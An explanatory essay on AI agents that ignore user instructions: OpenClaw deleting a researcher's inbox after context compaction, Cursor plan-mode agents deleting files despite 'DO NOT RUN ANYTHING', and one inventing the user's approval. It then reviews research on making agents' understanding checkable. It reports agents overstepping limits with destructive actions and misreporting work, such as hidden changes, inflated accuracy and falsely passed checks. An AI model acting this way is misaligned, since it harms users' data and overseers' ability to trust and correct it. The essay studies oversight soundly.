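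Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Her explanation is plausible, but *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened, and suggests that the agent may have fallen back on its instructions for the toy inbox. Yue had also gone through the agent's files beforehand to remove lines telling it to be proactive, and said she might have missed one.

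According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, when Yue asked the agent about her instruction, it answered that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This seems to contradict the idea that the instruction had vanished, but the agent could have recovered it later. Yue's question would have put the subject back into the conversation, and VelvetShark explains that OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session separately from the text the model is working with. The agent's claim to remember is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim to have panicked.

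Compaction is also a poor explanation for the ignored stop messages, which were the newest text in the conversation. OpenClaw's hard-coded stop command was the plain word "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Yue's messages contained other words, so the software probably treated them as ordinary chat.

OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for version 2026.2.24 list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Yue's post had drawn wide attention on 23 February. The notes don't name her, but two of her three commands are now on the list. The third, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the examples given. The software still recognizes a stop phrase only when it is sent on its own, a rule that a frightened user can't be expected to know.

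The underlying memory loss took longer to address. According to MyClaw, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that a plugin called Lossless-Claw could reduce forgetting after compaction, but that the team wanted to experiment with it further.

### How a summary loses an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) sets out when an agent compacts its history:

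**ℓ(Hᵗ) ≥ α × L_max**

Here Hᵗ is the conversation up to turn *t*, ℓ(Hᵗ) is its length in tokens, L_max is the model's limit, and α is the fraction of the limit at which compaction starts. At that point the agent replaces Hᵗ with a shorter version, C(Hᵗ), and the model works from that. A rule missing from the shorter version has no further effect unless the agent rereads it elsewhere.

A small trial can mislead, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens and α is 0.9, so compaction starts at 180,000. A toy inbox of 50 messages, at 500 tokens each, takes up 25,000 tokens and never triggers it. A real inbox of 2,000 messages takes up a million. If each summary is 10,000 tokens long, the agent compacts its history five times while reading the real inbox. An instruction with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has a 59% chance of surviving all five (0.9⁵). If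 every check of the toy inbox starts a new conversation, even weeks of success there don't test whether the instruction survives compaction.

Most popular agents have a model write the summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Codex, for example, sends the model the whole conversation with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. It then warns users that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

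*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions from the SWE-chat collection and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as specifications of what to build. In the log task, a summary might read "the user wants the old logs compressed; 30 of 40 done". This is accurate and would help the agent finish the job, but it omits "delete nothing", the instruction the user cared about most. The paper also found that no alternative consistently did better than an ordinary model-written summary, even when the agent saved the full earlier conversation to a file, which helps only if the agent rereads it.

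An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this fading from the deletion of safety rules during compaction. It cites Gamage, who found that agents break prohibitions more often as a conversation gets longer and attributed this to the model's attention being spread over more text. Putting the approved plan back into the conversation after every summary should repair a deletion. It might also help with fading, much as repeated plans helped agents in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

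Saving a rule to a file, the usual advice after a case like Yue's, doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. Lemkin's rules were already in a file, and the agent quoted them back to him after the deletion, though it may not have had them in its context when it ran the command. Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of OpenClaw's memory file effectively survive compaction, but read-only access would have protected Yue's emails even if the agent had forgotten every instruction.

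### Cursor's plan mode

In December 2025, a user posted a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), about an agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The user had asked the agent to investigate hung processes on a remote machine. The agent deleted files, killed unrelated processes and damaged a code repository, mostly with plan mode on. MintMCP's *Cursor AI Agent Executed Destructive Operations Despite Explicit User Instructions* puts the number of deleted files at about 70.

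The user had also written "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee gave the user's complaint unusually direct support, calling the problem a "critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". But the employee was still asking for a screenshot and for confirmation that plan mode had been on during the destructive commands, so Cursor had not yet verified the details. The agent itself wrote the longest account of the incident, at the user's request, and that account deserves the same caution as the other agents' explanations.

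The employee distinguished this from an earlier complaint, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, in which the agent left plan mode without input from the user and carried out a half-finished plan, creating almost 50 files. A warning against running commands during planning might not prevent that, because the session is no longer in plan mode.

Long conversations seem to make breaches more likely. In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, a user describes a second violation in a single session of about 110,000 tokens, despite reminders from the system. In March 2026, Carlos_Pineiro reported in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode* that the agent had built a feature while he was still planning it. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and advised starting a fresh chat. In another thread, *Plan mode triggers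 code changes*, they explained that the model is more likely to lose the constraint in long threads. A block in the software wouldn't weaken as the conversation grew, which implies that the restriction depended at least partly on text the model had to keep following, as Ronacher found in Claude Code. Cursor later told Pineiro that an update had fixed the problem.

Software that tracks the mode can fail too. In *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a user describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that asked a clarifying question about the scope of the work. The user's answer settled only the scope, but the agent then tried to leave plan mode. The system rejected the switch, then notified the model that it was in agent mode, and the user had to step in. Cursor's staff suspected that the rejection had collided with the mode update, which would mean the model was wrongly notified that it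 could act. They said they were tracking similar reports but could not give a date for a fix.

*AI implementing plans without acceptance* is the report most damaging to the idea of a read-back. It describes an agent that wrote a plan, started on it at once, and then claimed that the user had written "Implement the plan as specified", which the user had not. Cursor's staff confirmed that plan mode was skipping the wait for approval. They treated the invented approval as a high-priority issue and asked for a screenshot to see where the sentence had appeared. A line of chat is weak proof of consent, whether it came from the model or from Cursor's own software. An approval would be much harder to invent if the software recorded it from the user's click and checked for it before allowing any edit.

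## Trials of other ways to show what an agent has understood

When an agent restates a request in prose, it chooses which details to include and may leave out the one the user would have objected to. As alternatives, researchers have tried tools that translate the finished program back into plain language, ask the user to confirm example results, list the agent's assumptions, or make the agent look for choices that nobody has settled.

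Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers" from this list.

| Row | Name | Email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria Silva | address A |
| 2 | Maria Silva | address B |
| 3 | Jon Park | address C |
| 4 | Jonathan Park | address C |

The owner uses "duplicates" to mean customers with the same email address, so row 4 should be deleted. The agent thinks it means customers with the same name, so it is about to delete row 2, which belongs to a different Maria Silva, and keep both entries for Jon Park.

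| Form | What the owner reads | What it exposes | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "I will remove duplicate customers and keep one record of each." | The agent will delete rows | How the agent recognises a duplicate |
| Back-translation | "Delete each row whose Name equals the Name in an earlier row." | The agent compares names | Which real customers will disappear |
| Test case | "Two customers are called Maria Silva and have different email addresses. Afterwards, one is left. Is that right?" | The agent would delete a real customer | Every case not in the test, such as the two Parks |

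The prose could have said "customers with the same name", but nothing required the model to mention that rule. The back-translation has to include it because the program can't run without some rule for comparing rows. An owner who has never had two customers with the same name might still approve that line. The test is harder to misjudge because it shows a result. None of the three mentions Maria Silva's past orders, which the database might delete along with her row.

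### Clearer prose

People can miss mistakes in a prose explanation even when they have good reason to look. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of eight data analyses by an AI. The researchers checked that the explanations matched the code, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment. Participants still caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions. They were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones, and most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays.

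Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 more people. They divided the accounts into clear steps, and for half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary prose and four of nine who saw the steps with alternatives. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

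Listing the options an agent rejected therefore does not reliably make users more critical. Many of the alternatives in this study were technical, such as a different measure of statistical error. A shop owner would find it much easier to judge an alternative like "match by email address instead".

Some users don't read what an agent writes. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), people who made maps with GitHub Copilot largely ignored its debugging instructions and its summaries of its edits, even though more than half of them at some point got code that produced no map.

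### Translating the program back

The old database interface TQA turned its query back into English for the user to check. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues did something similar for spreadsheets in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023). A user types a request, and a language model writes a short Python program, which the user never sees. Ordinary software then translates the program into a list of steps that the user can edit.

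In their example, a journalist asks for astronauts' average mission length. The program divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for a space shuttle flight, appears in the list of missions. Astronauts who never flew on the shuttle get an empty cell. The journalist finds the faulty rule in the second step and changes it to count the commas between missions and add one.

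The tool runs the program first and shows the steps beside the result, so this isn't a full read-back. That was safe in the experiment because the tool could add columns but couldn't overwrite the user's data. A tool that deletes customer records would have to show the steps before running anything.

Twelve people tried the method and twelve tried an alternative. The alternative asked users to break the task into steps themselves and specify what kind of result they expected; it was not a prose restatement. Everyone solved all three tasks, so the study could not show whether back-translation helps people find more errors. People who saw the translated steps took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average, against 27 minutes 51 seconds for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

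The evidence in favour comes from what participants did and said. One task was to count the Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the program sometimes counted the games the city had hosted instead. One participant saw "Host City" in the steps, knew at once why the answer was wrong, and redirected the tool to the "Winner" column. The duplicate customers raise the same problem because two columns fit the words of the request. Participants with translated steps were also more likely to recognise a partly correct answer and build on it.

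Editing the steps brings back some of the uncertainty, because the model has to write a new program from them. When Liu, Sarkar and colleagues fed the steps back to the model unedited, the new program gave the same output only about 85% of the time. Once a user has approved the steps, it would be safer to run the exact program they came from.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to longer programs. Its translation also relies mostly on fixed rules. A language model then compares the translation with the request, highlights suspicious lines and asks the user about them. After the user has settled these, the system checks the code against the approved description with *bounded model checking*, which searches all possible runs up to a set limit for one that breaks a stated property.

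Before building the system, they studied about 200 bugs each from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two experienced programmers judged that 82% of DeepSeek's bugs and 83% of Claude's were visible in the plain-language translation. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request left something unspecified, such as whether to keep certain records, and the model made a plausible guess. The bugs that weren't visible mostly concerned details of Python, such as what a library function does internally.

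In the earlier formula, these percentages are closest to *r*, the chance that a restatement reveals a mistake. They are little help in estimating *n*, the chance that a user notices it, because the two programmers could see the failed tests and error messages.

With the whole system, the share of tasks that the first program solved rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the setting. Yuan and colleagues also report that users got a better balance between checking time and correct code than with rival methods. The highlighting saves reading, but the user again depends on the model's judgment, because the crucial line stays unmarked if the model doesn't identify comparing names as odd.

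*NaturalEdit* (2025) applies the idea to existing code, which developers change by editing a linked summary. In its study, 20 developers rated their own understanding of the changes. Such ratings are weak evidence that they would notice a mistake, since people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were confident even when they missed silent defects.

No translation can show whether the program does what the user wants. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that the intention exists only in the user's mind, so software cannot test a program against it directly.

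### Confirming examples

Users may find it easier to recognise a wrong result than a wrong rule. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time and discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer.

To keep the number of questions low, TiCoder starts with the test that divides the programs most evenly. If *P* programs pass a test and *F* fail it, its score is:

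**score = min(P, F) / max(P, F)**

Suppose the model has written four programs for the duplicate customers. Two compare names, one compares email addresses, and one requires both to match.

| Two customers have... | Proposed result | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same name and the same email | One remains | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| the same name but different emails | One remains | 2 | 2 | 1 |
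| different names but the same email | One remains | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

TiCoder shows the owner the test with the same name and different emails. The owner says the result is wrong, so both programs that compare names are eliminated. The test with different names and the same email now separates the remaining two programs. The owner says its result is right, which leaves only the program that compares email addresses.

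This works because the candidates disagree. If all four had compared names, every test would score 0, and TiCoder would have no basis for picking the test that reveals the problem. Like clarifying questions, it therefore tends to miss a misunderstanding that the model is confident about.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five. They did one task without TiCoder, one in which they judged two tests as right or wrong, and one in which they supplied the expected output for two tests.

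| | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging tests more than doubled the share of correct answers. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and neither was the improvement from supplying outputs. Some of the gain came from having less to read, because a participant who answered the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to compare. The experiment doesn't separate that benefit from any improvement in how well people understood the code.

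People also make mistakes about examples. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. But in another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them. Only about five people saw each version of a task, so neither result is strong evidence.

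A wrong answer about a test does more damage than an overlooked line of prose, because it makes TiCoder discard every correct program, and later answers can't bring them back. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want users to be able to skip a test they are unsure about.

They also ran TiCoder on two sets of programming problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly, so the results are an upper limit for real users. They report that five questions raised the success rate by an average of about 46 percentage points, but the 14 pairs of results they list for users who supply outputs show an average gain of about 34 points.

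Yuan and colleagues, whose system outperformed TiCoder in their own comparison, object that tests check only some of what a program does. Examples are also hard to judge in data analysis. The shop owner knows whether two Maria Silvas are different people, but few users could tell whether a sales forecast of 4,212 is right just by looking at it.

### Listing requirements and assumptions

Back-translation and tests need a finished program, and an agent that works through websites doesn't have one before it acts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such an agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, which lets the user edit the agent's plan and then shows its actions as text and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

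In the first study, participants used the standard display while the agent did three tasks at once. In the runs that finished on time and without technical problems, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and several noticed something doubtful but didn't look into it.

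The agent often couldn't find the aquarium's youth price. In six runs it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. The agent estimated the price only after its search failed, so a user could not have found the estimate in the plan beforehand.

The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its actions, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a *specification*. The specification listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what the agent had assumed. The researchers made all three by hand. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was right, and could still open the full record.

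| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Account with links | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took about a third longer. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is worrying for plan modes, because a plan describes a process and usually looks reasonable.

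In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification directly to the agent's record and screenshots, and compared this new interface with the standard one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
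| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts follow from the averages that the researchers published.)

The new interface did not help people find more errors. Its small lead in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the standard display. People who found an error may have found it faster with the new interface, but there were so few participants that the difference could be due to chance. The clearest change was that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it.

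The tick marks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so an agent that wrongly reported meeting a requirement still got a green tick. The same thing could happen with any checklist an agent fills in about its own work. Participants could also use a web browser, and many used it to redo the task, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Some said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

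Participants valued the list of assumptions. In the customer example, the owner needs to see the line "Assumed that customers with the same name are the same person." If the agent shows it only after deleting the rows, the owner also needs a backup to restore them.

### Looking for unresolved choices

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, have the agent look for such assumptions at set points in its work. They added three reviews to Codex:

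- **Ambiguity review** takes place after the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out. The agent checks whether the goal, the measure of success and the permitted changes are clear. If an important choice is still open, it asks the user before doing any work that depends on it.
- **Adjustment review** takes place before the agent reports back, if a tool has failed or the agent has changed its approach. The agent compares what it did with the original request and plan, and decides whether a change needs further checks, disclosure or the user's approval.
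- **Result review** also comes before the report. The agent checks whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

Software triggers the reviews, but Codex makes the judgments. It has to inspect the relevant code and records before it can file an assessment. A tool groups each request with its actions and results, so Codex doesn't have to search the whole history.

Ambiguity review should lead the agent to ask whether "duplicate" means the same name or the same email address. But if the plan already says "match customers by name", the agent may not notice that the question is still open. The user would then have to find the mistake by reading the plan.

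Adjustment review deals with departures from a plan but doesn't prevent them, whereas an executor that enforces the plan can. In the log-cleaning task, the failed compression command would trigger a review before the agent reported back. The user would then probably learn that the agent had deleted the original logs, but too late to prevent it.

Sun and colleagues tried the reviews on five research tasks, which they adapted from problems other people had reported. Codex did each task once with the reviews and once without.

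| Problem | Without the reviews | With the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The plan didn't rank two measures of success | Chose one and explained this afterwards | Asked first |
| A workaround changed how the program used random numbers | Didn't mention the change | Restored the original method and reran the test |
| Extra training data included altered copies of test examples | Reported better accuracy | Disclosed the overlap and rejected the gain |
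| A check of an online service used a saved response | Reported that the check had passed | Reported that it hadn't tested the live service |
| One method got far more tuning than its rival | Recommended that method | Warned that the tuning might explain its lead |

The task with two measures required a choice between accuracy and recall, the share of real cases that a classifier finds. Without the reviews, Codex chose accuracy, which rose from 70% to 80% while recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the reviews, Codex asked the user, who also chose accuracy. The reviews let the user make a decision that could sharply reduce recall.

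Five pairs of single runs are enough to show that the procedure can work, but not how often it does. Every task contained a known problem, so the runs also can't show how often the reviews would interrupt a user unnecessarily.

Sun and colleagues asked models whether coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection contained a decision that the user should check. Half of the sessions did. With the evidence-grouping tool, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that needed a check and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two groups.

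These false alarms would take up much of a user's attention if only one task in ten had a real problem, as in the earlier example. In a thousand tasks, GLM-5.3 would catch 54 of the 100 problems and raise 144 false alarms, so about one in four of its warnings would be justified. For GPT-5.6 Luna, about one warning in nine would be justified.

Without the tool, both models caught fewer real problems and raised more false alarms, so organising the evidence helps. But it can't fix most of the remaining errors. In a related test on 100 such sessions, three models had to identify the decision the user later objected to. Each failed on more than half the sessions, and in every failure Sun and colleagues examined, the model had the relevant evidence.
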